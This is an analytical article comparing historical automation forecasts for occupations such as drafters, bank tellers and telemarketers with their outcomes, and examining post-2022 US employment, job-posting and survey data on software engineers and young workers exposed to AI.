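Truck drivers became the standard example of a doomed occupation in the mid-2010s, when several companies were testing self-driving trucks. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, estimated that driverless trucks could eliminate up to 4.4 million of the 6.4 million professional driving jobs in the United States and Europe by 2030.

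The forecast still has a few years to run, but employment was still rising in 2019. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the United States had 1.80 million heavy truck drivers in 2008, 1.96 million in 2018 and 2.03 million in 2019. Employment grew by about 9 percent between 2008 and 2018. The BLS had projected 13 percent, so it was too optimistic, while the automation writers were much too pessimistic. Some of those writers had also counted three million American jobs at risk by using a broader category that includes delivery drivers. Many heavy trucks, such as cement mixers, also never make the long motorway journeys that suit automation best.

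Driverless freight was late mainly because the trucks could not yet do the work. In 2025, eight years after the forecast, the American company Aurora began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston with a handful of trucks. Even several hundred would be few compared with two million drivers. The delay is a good reason to distrust engineers' launch dates, but it shows little about what happens once a machine works. Coding agents do work, so the delay in trucking offers software engineers little reassurance.

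### Drafters and computer-aided design

Drafting is the closest parallel in engineering, because computer-aided design (CAD) software worked and firms adopted it. CAD replaced the drawing board with a screen, so a drafter could change a dimension without redrawing the whole sheet.

In *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984), the Office of Technology Assessment told the US Congress that it expected computer-aided design (CAD) to reduce demand for drafters "unless trends in product markets lead design activity to grow substantially". CAD saved the most time on details and revisions, which were the drafter's work, and much less on design. As terminals spread and became easier to use, engineers would also have less reason to hand drawings to a specialist. But the office thought demand for existing drafters would last "for quite some time", because firms were retraining them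 to use the new systems. It also reported that Tupperware had hired more drafters after buying CAD, because the department could produce more.

Salzman (1989), in *Computer-aided design*, compared the adoption of CAD with drafting employment in the aerospace and car industries and found that employment rose as adoption rose, contrary to many projections. The software may not have created the jobs, since firms with more design work had more reason to buy it, and military spending was driving much of the demand for aerospace engineers at the time. But in these two industries, which adopted CAD early, design work grew by more than enough to offset the labour the software saved.

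Official counts of drafters were around 300,000 for much of the 1980s and 1990s and fell to 216,000 in 2002, but part of that drop may be due to the government's reclassification of occupations in 2000. By 2002 nearly all drafters used CAD. The Department of Labor expected their number to grow more slowly than average until 2012, because architects and engineers were using the software too. Athens Tech's college catalogue *Drafting Technology* lists 251,900 drafters in 2008. About 9 percent of them worked in specialties that the 2002 count does not seem to have included. Without those specialties, the number grew about 6 percent from 2002 to 2008.

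The official projection was for the number of drafters to grow 4 percent by 2018, but by 2020 there were 191,800, which was 24 percent fewer than in 2008. The deep recession that began around 2008 was part of the cause, because drafters depend on construction and manufacturing. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters* gives the reason that the Office of Technology Assessment had foreseen, which is that CAD, together with newer software that models a whole building, lets engineers and architects do many tasks that used to go to drafters. The decline then slowed, and the bureau projects little or no change in the number of drafters between 2024 and 2034.

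Engineers did much better. The United States had about 1.1 million of them in 1980 and about 1.6 million in 2008, although definitions may have changed in between. The Office of Technology Assessment had expected demand for engineers to rise during the 1980s, and automation to slow the growth of engineering jobs in manufacturing after that. One aerospace company predicted that it might need up to a third fewer engineering staff, and 80 percent fewer for some production tasks. According to the software firm Leo AI, which quotes official projections, the number of mechanical engineers will grow by 9 percent between 2024 and 2034.

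Computer programmers and software developers have followed much the same course as drafters and engineers. In both fields, the people who decided on the design kept their jobs and took over some of the work of those who carried it out. A 1984 forecast that CAD would eliminate "engineering jobs" would have been wrong about engineers and, eventually, partly right about drafters. The comparison will no longer hold if AI also takes over the design, which CAD never did.

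### Bank tellers

People who think automation fears are exaggerated often cite bank tellers. The first US cash machine appeared in 1969, and there were about 100,000 by 1990. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, writes that many people in the 1980s assumed tellers would soon be obsolete, though he names none of them and gives no dates. Teller employment instead stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine* gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. If both accounts are right, most of the growth came in the 1970s, before cash machines were common, so the machines explain little of it.

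The usual explanation for the stability is that cash machines made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them. According to Finch Capital's *Innovative technology is displacing workers to new jobs*, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Together, these changes imply about 7 percent fewer tellers in urban branches, so the new branches almost made up for the smaller staff at each one.

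Banks opened more branches partly because branches had become cheaper, and partly because many states relaxed their limits on them in the 1980s and 1990s (Conversable Economist, *ATMs and a rising number of bank tellers*, 2015). Tellers' work also changed, from handling cheques and cash to solving customers' financial problems. A forecaster in 1980 would have needed to foresee both the new laws and the new duties.

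Bank teller employment began to decline around 2010, which Schickling attributes to mobile banking. Cash machines had taken over one of the teller's tasks, but customers still went to the branch for other things until phones let them skip the visit. The share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. A law passed in 2000 had helped by giving electronic signatures the same force as ink, which let banks offer services entirely online. The 2008 financial crisis probably contributed too, because the decline followed it so closely.

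The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) forecast a decline in bank teller jobs but badly underestimated its speed. In 2017 it projected that the number of tellers would fall by about 8 percent over ten years, from 502,700 in 2016. Bankrate (2019) found that the number had already fallen by slightly more than that a year after the forecast. By 2025 it was 339,200, according to the BLS's *Tellers*, a fall of 33 percent with a year of the forecast period left. The BLS now projects another 13 percent fall by 2035.

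Estimates of the loss of teller jobs since 2010 vary by source. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts it at nearly 30 percent, but it would be more than 40 percent if there were 600,000 tellers in 2010. The institute also found that advertisements for teller jobs had fallen by almost two thirds, twice as much as employment. Banks were cutting teller jobs largely by not replacing people who left, which hurts newcomers more than existing staff.

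### Telephone operators, telemarketers and translators

Few occupations have disappeared as completely as that of the telephone operator, who connected calls by plugging cables into a switchboard. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, but the number of operators kept growing for decades because Americans made many more calls and telephone companies replaced their switchboards one town at a time. There were roughly 350,000 operators around 1950, and there are a few thousand today. Connecting calls was nearly the whole job, so automating it left operators with little else to do.

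The number of telemarketers in the United States fell faster, from 485,700 in 1999 to 307,700 in 2009 and 136,900 in 2019, a drop of about 72 percent in twenty years. (The 2019 figure comes from a broader BLS series that includes the self-employed, so the true drop was probably slightly larger.) More than a third of the jobs had gone by 2009, before deep learning was practical. The law protects radiologists, but the national do-not-call list, which opened in 2003, caused much of the loss in telemarketing by cutting callers off from customers.

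Employment of translators may now be falling, as it did for bank tellers. Google launched its free translation service in 2006 and greatly improved it in 2016 by switching to neural networks. The number of US interpreters and translators still rose from 50,900 in 2008 to 77,400 in 2019, and the BLS expected it to reach 92,900 by 2029. But if the 9 percent fall in the Chicago Fed's figures applied to the 2019 number, there would have been about 70,000 in 2024, and reaching the projection would take growth of nearly a third in five years.

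AI is only one possible cause of that fall. Still, translation was a clear example in 2019 of an occupation that technology had helped, and by 2024 it no longer was.

### What separates growth from decline

The share of a job's tasks that a machine can do is a weak guide to what happens to the job. Handling cash was the core of a teller's work, but the cash machine was less of a threat to tellers than services that let customers get what they wanted without meeting one at all. Drafters lost work when engineers could produce finished drawings themselves. The equivalent for software would be a manager or customer getting a working program from an agent without involving an engineer. People already do this for small personal programs. Whether firms will do it for their payroll systems is harder to predict, but knowing that would help a forecaster more than knowing the share of code that AI writes.

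Schickling thinks today's AI resembles the cash machine more than the phone, because it takes over certain tasks but leaves the way work is organized largely unchanged. That may be true of most offices, but it fits software less well, since coding agents now do many tasks from start to finish.

Demand matters just as much. Faster scans led doctors to order more of them, and cheaper advice seems to have increased demand for financial advisers. Automated advice services have existed since the early 2000s, yet the number of human advisers in the United States grew by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018, almost exactly as projected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests that the software may have expanded the market to people who could not have afforded an adviser. Telemarketing had no similar unmet demand that lower prices could release, because the people being called mostly wanted fewer calls.

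In most of these cases, the job losses came long after the technology first worked. The number of telephone operators was still rising half a century after the first automatic exchange. There were about 300,000 drafters a decade after the Office of Technology Assessment wrote its report, and the number of translators kept growing for more than ten years after free online translation appeared. Mobile banking is the exception, with teller numbers falling within a few years of the first banking apps. A forecast of heavy losses within five years of a new tool would usually have predicted them too early.

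Employment could fall quickly once a decline began. Expressed as a constant five-year rate, it fell about 20 percent for tellers between 2016 and 2025, about 30 percent for telemarketers between 2008 and 2018, and about 11 percent for drafters between 2008 and 2020. Official forecasters underestimated the declines for tellers and telemarketers and predicted growth for drafters. The long delays therefore do not protect someone who enters an occupation just as it starts to shrink, and it is hard to tell from employment figures in the years of growth when the decline will start.

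The table sets the forecasts beside the results. All counts are for the United States.

| Occupation | Forecast | At the start | At the due date | Latest count here | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Hinton, 2016: AI does the work better by 2021, or 2026 at most | 2016 level | About 10% higher in 2026 | About 10% higher | More scans; reading is part of a larger job; the law requires a doctor |
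| Heavy-truck drivers | International Transport Forum, 2017: up to 69% of US and European drivers redundant by 2030 | 1.96 million (2018) | Due in 2030 | 2.03 million (2019) | The technology was late |
| Drafters | Office of Technology Assessment, 1984: fewer drafters unless design work grows; no date | About 300,000 (older definition) | None set | 191,800 (2020) | Design work grew first; later, engineers did the drawings themselves |
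| Drafters | BLS: 4% growth, 2008–18 | 251,900 | 191,800 (2020, nearest count) | 191,800 (2020) | Recession; engineers and architects using the software |
| Bank tellers | Common view in the 1980s: soon obsolete; no date | Broadly stable, 1980–2010 | None set | 339,200 (2025) | More branches, then mobile banking |
| Bank tellers | BLS, 2017: 8% fall by 2026 | 502,700 (2016) | Due in 2026 | 339,200 (2025) | Mobile banking |
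| Telemarketers | BLS: 11% fall, 2008–18 | 341,600 | 167,700 | 136,900 (2019) | Call blocking and the do-not-call list |
| Interpreters and translators | BLS: 20% growth, 2019–29 | 77,400 | Due in 2029 | About 9% lower by 2024 (different survey) | Unclear; possibly AI and the pandemic |
| Telephone operators | None | About 350,000 (around 1950) | None set | A few thousand | Automatic exchanges took over nearly the whole job |

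## What employment data show for software engineers since 2022

The United States has more software developers than it had in 2022 but far fewer computer programmers. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of others their age, though economists disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused. These figures are enough to judge some of the predictions, but four years of data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't show what AI will do to software engineers' jobs. Employment of drafters, bank tellers and translators held up for years after their work began to be automated.

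### More developers, fewer programmers

Bessen counted a record 2.5 million US software developers in February 2026, an increase of over 400,000, or about a fifth, since ChatGPT appeared a little over three years earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which uses employer reports, gives a lower figure, 1,687,890 in May 2025, up 10 percent from May 2022. Bessen's count probably comes from the household survey, which has long shown more developers than employer reports do. Monthly figures in that survey fluctuate, so the trend is more reliable than the February record.

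The employer survey also covers the occupations closest to developers:

| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,534,790 | 1,687,890 | +10% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 97,350 | 113,330 | +16% |
| Quality assurance analysts and testers | 196,420 | 186,740 | −5% |
| Web developers | 88,620 | 70,190 | −21% |
| Computer programmers | 132,740 | 92,230 | −31% |
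| All five | 2,049,920 | 2,150,380 | +5% |

The two occupations that grew involve the most design work, much as engineering jobs outlasted drafting jobs. Some programmers and web developers probably now do similar work under a new title, so total employment, which rose 5 percent, is more reliable than the counts for individual occupations.

These counts lag because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combines six rounds of survey responses collected over three years. Five of the six rounds used for the May 2025 figures came before Anthropic released Claude Code in late February 2025. If firms had begun to cut developers sharply once coding agents spread, the figures would barely show it yet.

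The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that programmer employment would fall 10 percent from 2023 to 2033, but its count for 2024 was already 13 percent below the 2023 level. Fortune (2025) reported that the 12-month average of programmer employment had fallen 27.5 percent over two years and that the United States had fewer programmers than at any time since 1980.

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) examined employment growth rather than its level. They used job descriptions to identify occupations that involve a lot of programming, which employ about 3.7 percent of US workers. Employment in these occupations kept growing after ChatGPT appeared, but the growth rate nearly halved, according to The Decoder. About a third of coders write software under contract for other companies, so Crane and Soto controlled for slower growth in the industries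 where coders work. They found that it did not account for the slowdown, and infer that something affected coders in particular at around that time.

Employment of developers can reach a record even as its growth slows sharply. Displacement is a shortfall against what employment would otherwise have been, so the slowdown is better evidence about it than the record is. But the slowdown is weak evidence that AI was responsible, because the years before ChatGPT included a hiring boom that was unlikely to last. Firms in every industry may have hired too many engineers, and a correction would also look like a shock to one occupation.

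### Job postings and pay

In 2021, with interest rates near zero and the pandemic pushing shops, schools and offices online, firms hired software engineers freely, but hiring soon fell. Between May 2022, when the labour market peaked, and May 2026, US job postings fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search website Indeed. But postings for exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't have started the decline.

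Software postings have since recovered somewhat, though from a low level. Between the release of Claude Code and mid-2026 they rose almost 15 percent, while postings for all jobs fell 7 percent. On an index that sets February 2020 at 100, software postings stood at about 63 when Claude Code came out. They had reached 71 a year later, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), and about 72.5 by June 2026, when postings for all jobs were back at roughly 100.

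Indeed's economists think the timing of the recovery in software hiring matters, and they found that other occupations exposed to AI also rebounded more than unexposed ones. This doesn't fit the prediction that coding agents would shut down hiring. It is much less clear that agents caused the recovery, since the occupations that rebounded most had also fallen furthest and so had the most to regain.

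Senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent, with some postings in both groups. The 29 percent of the increase that came from roles that were not senior means the figures don't support the conclusion of Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) that AI is "locking out everyone except the experts".

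Postings have changed in content as well as number. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analyzed 9.4 million of the 188 million job postings that US employers placed online between January 2021 and June 2025. They had a language model list the tasks in each posting and judge which ones AI could speed up. The share of such tasks rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, about half of the decline came from firms advertising for different kinds of job, and about 40 percent from firms rewriting the same kinds of job to include fewer of these tasks. A count of developers does not capture the rewriting, because the job titles stay the same. An obvious weakness of the method is that it relies on a single AI system to judge what AI could do.

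Pay has risen slowly. The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, up 2.2 percent from $133,080 a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Advertised pay in software development rose 2.1 percent in the year to December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Both increases were probably a little below inflation. By comparison, radiologists' pay rose 9 percent in one year when hospitals were short of them. Median pay can also rise because firms stop hiring juniors, who earn the least. Programmers' median pay grew more slowly than developers', from $99,700 in 2023 to $100,390 in 2025.

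### Britain, South Korea and elsewhere

British postings look much like American ones. *AI is creating a two-speed jobs market in the UK, Indeed says* (Anghel, 2026) reports that software postings in mid-2026 were 14 percent higher than in January 2025, while all vacancies were about 10 percent lower. Senior and AI-related roles again accounted for much of the increase. Postings fell by more than a tenth in accounting and marketing, which also have many tasks exposed to AI, but they fell by more than a tenth in retail and manufacturing too, which AI has hardly touched. Manufacturing postings were down 58 percent since June 2022. British employers were facing higher employment costs and a weak economy, and AI is a poor explanation for the fall in manufacturing postings.

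Software's share of all job postings has also risen in most of the other large economies Indeed follows, but it is still falling in France and Germany.

The contraction has been sharpest in South Korea, where IT job postings fell 43 percent between 2023 and 2024, according to figures cited in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026). Only 4.4 percent of the postings were for beginners. The big technology companies there have largely stopped recruiting new graduates in annual cohorts. Yu and Moon interviewed eight students or recent graduates and six senior engineers about how the work had changed. The seniors now gave AI the small bug fixes and routine features that they once handed to a junior. The participants came from the researchers' own networks, so the interviews can't show how common this is, but they illustrate how AI could lead a firm to stop hiring juniors without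 anyone losing their current job.

### Workers in their early twenties

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", their study of those records, in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

1. They take only firms that have used ADP continuously for five years, so that a firm changing its payroll provider does not look like a loss of jobs. In the version that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates every month, this leaves 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022.
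2. They rank more than 730 occupations by exposure and divide them into five groups.
3. They follow employment in each group by age from November 2022.
4. They compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups, which include software developers, with workers of the same age in the other three.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the number of young workers had fallen about 11 percent in occupations exposed to AI and grown about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. The paper finds no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses from AI across the economy.

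The 19 percent figure is a shortfall relative to other workers, and only about half of it comes from a fall in the number of young people employed. It also covers every highly exposed occupation, including customer service. For young software developers alone, Tech Times UK reports that the number employed fell by about 20 percent. In the Stanford data, employment has fallen a lot among the youngest developers, fallen a little among those a few years older, and risen among older ones.

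Total employment can grow despite losses of this size. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the sample in 2022, and about two thirds of workers of all ages were in the two most exposed groups. If the share was the same among young workers, an 11 percent fall in employment for those in the exposed groups amounted to about half a percent of all jobs in the sample.

Firms seem to have adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no matching rise in departures, and banks reduced their teller numbers in the same way. The losses came in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task outright, while employment held steady or grew where people mainly use it as an aid. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on practice. New computer science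 graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the patterns descriptive and are more careful about the cause than most people who quote them. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and part of it was already opening before generative AI came into wide use. It is also larger in the ADP firms than in national surveys. Since the researchers improved their data processing, the estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and all computer occupations, so the technology industry's slump after 2021 can't be the only cause.

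### Whether the trouble started before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct challenge to the view that ChatGPT caused the deterioration. It uses monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in a given occupation was claiming benefits. People in AI-exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim benefits than, say, construction workers. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and the risk in the most exposed jobs levelled off after the launch.

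A study of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles found that students who graduated from 2021 onward went into jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes had, a decline that began before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses had covered more of the material that language models handle well found their first job sooner, and they earned more if that job was in a highly exposed occupation.

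Frank and colleagues point to interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022. In their model, the loss of advantage closely tracks the Fed's rate. The period after ChatGPT looks very bad for exposed workers if the model omits the rate, but exposure after ChatGPT explains almost nothing further once the rate is included.

The early 2022 timing is a problem for attributing the whole decline to AI, because AI could not do a junior analyst's work then. But unemployment claims are a poor way to detect the effect in the payroll study, which comes from firms not hiring. As Frank and colleagues acknowledge, a graduate whom nobody hired usually can't claim unemployment insurance. The LinkedIn data do include graduates, but only those who found a job within three years, and the data end in December 2024. The claims data also show unemployment risk for computer and mathematical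 workers rising after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California and Washington, where much of the US software industry is based.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already addressed interest rates in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They showed that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, and that AI-exposed young workers lost ground both in occupations that react strongly to rates and in those that don't. But they conceded that, after accounting for each firm's overall hiring, the decline among exposed young workers becomes statistically clear only in 2024. They think other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall.

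The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles imply. Both accept that something other than AI started the decline. They disagree about the period since 2024, when AI tools had become good enough to matter. The payroll gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is hard to explain by rates alone. Frank and colleagues' data end before most of the past year's widening.

In a Census Bureau study, Lee Tucker used government records covering nearly all private employers and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12.4 percent in industries exposed to AI, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. He attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy. His data identify workers' industries but not their occupations, so a bank's receptionist and its programmer count as equally exposed.

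### Young workers after 2001 and 2008

Young people usually suffer most when hiring slows, with or without a new technology. To test how unusual the recent pattern is, Meng and Chen (*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) applied today's AI exposure ratings to the years after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions. They measured how far young workers in exposed industries fell behind young workers elsewhere, then subtracted the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44.

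| Period | Relative fall for young workers in exposed industries |
|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | 15% |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 18% |
| 2022 to the end of 2025 | 16% |

Similar falls occurred in 2001 and 2008, before today's language models existed, so a fall of this size can happen without AI. In those episodes exposed industries also shed older workers, but this time the number of older workers held steady or rose slightly. The United States also had no recession after 2022, and the recent fall is outside the usual range for periods without a recession. Any explanation that excludes AI therefore needs another shock that hit young office workers as hard as a recession but spared older ones. The best candidates are higher interest rates and the correction after the hiring boom.

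The size of the fall depends heavily on the method. When Meng and Chen used the household survey, which does record occupations, they found a relative fall of 12 percent by comparing national totals. When they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the fall was only 2 percent and could easily have been due to chance. The number of young people in exposed jobs in that survey had hardly changed since 2022, so the relative fall came from growth in other groups.

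### Workplaces that use AI and workplaces that don't

Most of these studies compare occupations, so they can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring were the ones using AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could check this in Denmark because they linked surveys on chatbot use to official pay and employment records. Almost everyone used chatbots in workplaces that encouraged them, yet Frank and colleagues report that the second round of surveys showed no measurable effect on earnings. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs has also declined in Denmark, but the decline was no larger in workplaces that encouraged AI.

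The Danish result is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause because it comes closest to observing the supposed cause directly. But Denmark is small, its firms adopted AI differently from American ones, and the result could miss companies that freeze junior hiring because they expect AI to take over the work next year, whether or not their staff use a chatbot now.

Firm-level evidence from the United States is mixed. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that firms that adopted generative AI slowed their hiring of juniors. Other researchers found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot later hired more entry-level software engineers. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a study in which firms that bought AI services grew by 10 percent over the next two years, with the heaviest spenders accounting for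 most of the growth. Growing firms can better afford new tools, so these findings don't show that AI caused the growth.

The review also reports that unemployment rose between 2022 and 2026 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The rate for new graduates rose more, by 1.6 points in three years, to 5.6 percent in early 2026. The reviewers, one of whom ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025, conclude that AI's effect on total employment is probably small but that it may have contributed to the graduates' difficulties.

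### How much job loss a "no effect" result can hide

When a study finds no clear effect on employment, there may be none, or the data may be too noisy to reveal it. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculated how large a loss two well-known studies with such findings could have missed. One is from the Budget Lab at Yale University and the other is by Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study.

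1. Employed Americans used generative AI in 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. An hour spent with AI therefore saved about 0.36 of an hour, or 22 minutes.
2. Suppose that employers turned every saved hour into fewer jobs. An occupation whose workers used AI for a tenth of their time would then lose about 3.6 percent of its jobs. Meng and Chen treat this as the benchmark for the worst case.
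3. They re-estimated both studies from the household survey and took the largest loss that the margin of error allowed. On the Budget Lab's method it was 0.39 for each unit of AI time, and on Chandar's it was 0.45. Both are above the benchmark.

Neither study can rule out that every hour saved became lost employment. A comparison of 686 occupations in the employer survey could not rule it out either. Its margin of error would have to be less than half as large to do so.

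In the worst case, AI would have eliminated about two to three and a half million of the roughly 155 million jobs in the employer survey, a loss that the economists who found "no effect" could have missed. With a bound of 0.39 and AI used in 6.3 percent of work hours, the loss could not have been much more than 2.5 percent of employment. The data are too weak to show that AI has eliminated no jobs, but they are evidence against the idea that it has already eliminated tens of millions.

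Meng and Chen's calculation relies on the strong assumptions that every occupation responds to AI in the same way and that people use it in proportion to their occupation's exposure score. They also chose some of their settings after seeing the results. The studies are just as compatible with no job losses. The averages are a poor guide to software engineers, because engineers use AI for a much larger part of their week than most people. If employers did convert saved time into job cuts, one would expect the cuts to appear first in software, but the number of developers has risen.

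### Verdicts on the predictions

The predictions from 2025 and 2026 can now be set against these figures.

| Prediction | Due | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios's version of Zuckerberg, January 2025: mid-level coders unnecessary, perhaps that year | End of 2025 | More developers; more senior postings | Failed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Roughly true at Anthropic, not elsewhere | Partly held |
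| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs go | May 2026 to May 2030 | Exposed workers aged 22–25 down 11% since late 2022 | Failed at one year; open until 2030 |
| Amodei, May 2025: unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | 5.6% even among new graduates | Failed at one year; open until 2030 |
| Hassabis, January 2026: AI begins to affect junior jobs that year | End of 2026 | Gap widened to 19% by June | Partly holds; cause disputed |
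| Amodei, January 2026: AI does most or all of engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Job data can't test it | Open for a few more weeks |
| Shumer, February 2026: capability for "massive disruption" | End of 2026 | No measure given | Can't be scored |
| McCrory, July 2026: no noticeable AI-driven rise in unemployment | July 2027 | No sign of one | Holding |
| BLS, August 2026: 1,892,600 developers | 2035 | 1,717,800 in 2025 | Too early |

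Of the predictions here about software engineers' jobs, only Axios's version of Zuckerberg's prediction has reached its deadline, and it was badly wrong. Zuckerberg himself gave a date only for when AI would have the capability. The employment figures fit the order that Amodei's March 2025 remarks implied, with programmers losing work before developers. But programmer employment had been falling since about 2000, so he was predicting that an old trend would continue.

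Hassabis's forecast best matches the evidence about young workers. It was modest, and he specified the group and the year. It would be fully right if AI were the main cause of the widening gap, but nobody has shown that.

Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs could still come true, but only if job losses suddenly speed up. The number of AI-exposed workers aged 22 to 25, used here as a stand-in for entry-level white-collar staff, has been falling by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, it would be about 15 percent lower in May 2030 than when he made the forecast. To halve by then, it would have to fall about five times as fast from now on. Some occupations have shrunk quickly. Telemarketing lost half its jobs in a decade, but the forecast requires a similar loss of entry-level jobs across all white-collar work in less than four years.

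## What people expect and why: surveys, layoff announcements and news coverage

Americans became more pessimistic about AI and jobs while the number of software developers was rising. In June 2026, 71 percent of US adults said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, and 5 percent expected more (Pew Research Center, 2026). When Pew asked the same question in August 2024, 64 percent expected fewer.

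These answers can't show that people overestimate near-term losses, because someone who expects fewer jobs by 2046 may expect no losses before 2031. A 1980 forecast of fewer bank tellers would have been wrong over 20 years but right over 40.

### The public, AI experts and economists

Pew also asked AI experts the same question. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, published in April 2025, 39 percent of the experts expected fewer jobs, 19 percent expected more and a third expected little difference. Overall, they were much less pessimistic than the public, but the two groups almost agreed about software engineers, according to Pew figures carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) and NBC Miami.

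| Occupation | US adults who expect fewer jobs in 20 years | AI experts who do |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |

One expert Pew interviewed, whose job is largely software engineering, said that automating code was exciting even though it was "in competition with my job". A single interview is poor evidence of what engineers in general expect.

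People also seem to expect AI to affect others more than themselves. In an earlier Pew poll reported by UPI (2023), 62 percent of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on jobholders over 20 years, but only 28 percent expected a major impact on themselves. About half expected little or no effect on their own lives. Some of them were surely right, since retired people have no job to lose. A "major impact" could also mean a change in duties or pay. The gap suggests that people overestimate the danger to others or underestimate the danger to themselves, but the poll can't show which. Younger people may now feel less safe, since Pew Research Center (2026) found that young adults had become as concerned about AI as people in their 30s and 40s.

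The best source on near-term expectations is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which reports a survey about 2030 that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance a great deal by 2030. The median respondent also expected only a small fall in labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), about as much as an ageing population would cause anyway. The economists put the chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress at 14 percent.

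So the public did not foresee a collapse in work by 2030, or at least not one that would make people give up looking for jobs. But labor force participation can miss job losses, because an engineer who loses her job and applies for another still counts as part of the labor force. Software developers also hold only about 1 percent of US jobs, so their numbers could halve without much effect on the national figure.

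### Employers' forecasts

Employer surveys usually ask about the next year or two, and one of the resulting forecasts can already be checked. In mid-2025, 32 percent of respondents to a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. In 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had done so over the previous year, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), and two thirds reported little or no change. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the 2026 sample as 1,719 responses from 97 countries, collected in May and June.

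Employers did not become more cautious in their forecasts after overestimating AI-related headcount cuts the year before. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 39 percent expected AI to reduce headcount over the following year. If they overestimated by the same proportion again, about 17 percent would report cuts in mid-2027.

The two rounds of the survey probably reached different people, and each respondent had to judge whether AI was the reason for a change in headcount. The survey also counts a firm that cut ten jobs the same as one that cut ten thousand. Still, the results are direct evidence that employers overestimated a near-term effect of AI by a factor of more than two. The same may well be true for engineers, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists software engineering among the three functions in which employers expected the largest reductions.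 In nearly every function, employers expected larger reductions than they had already seen.

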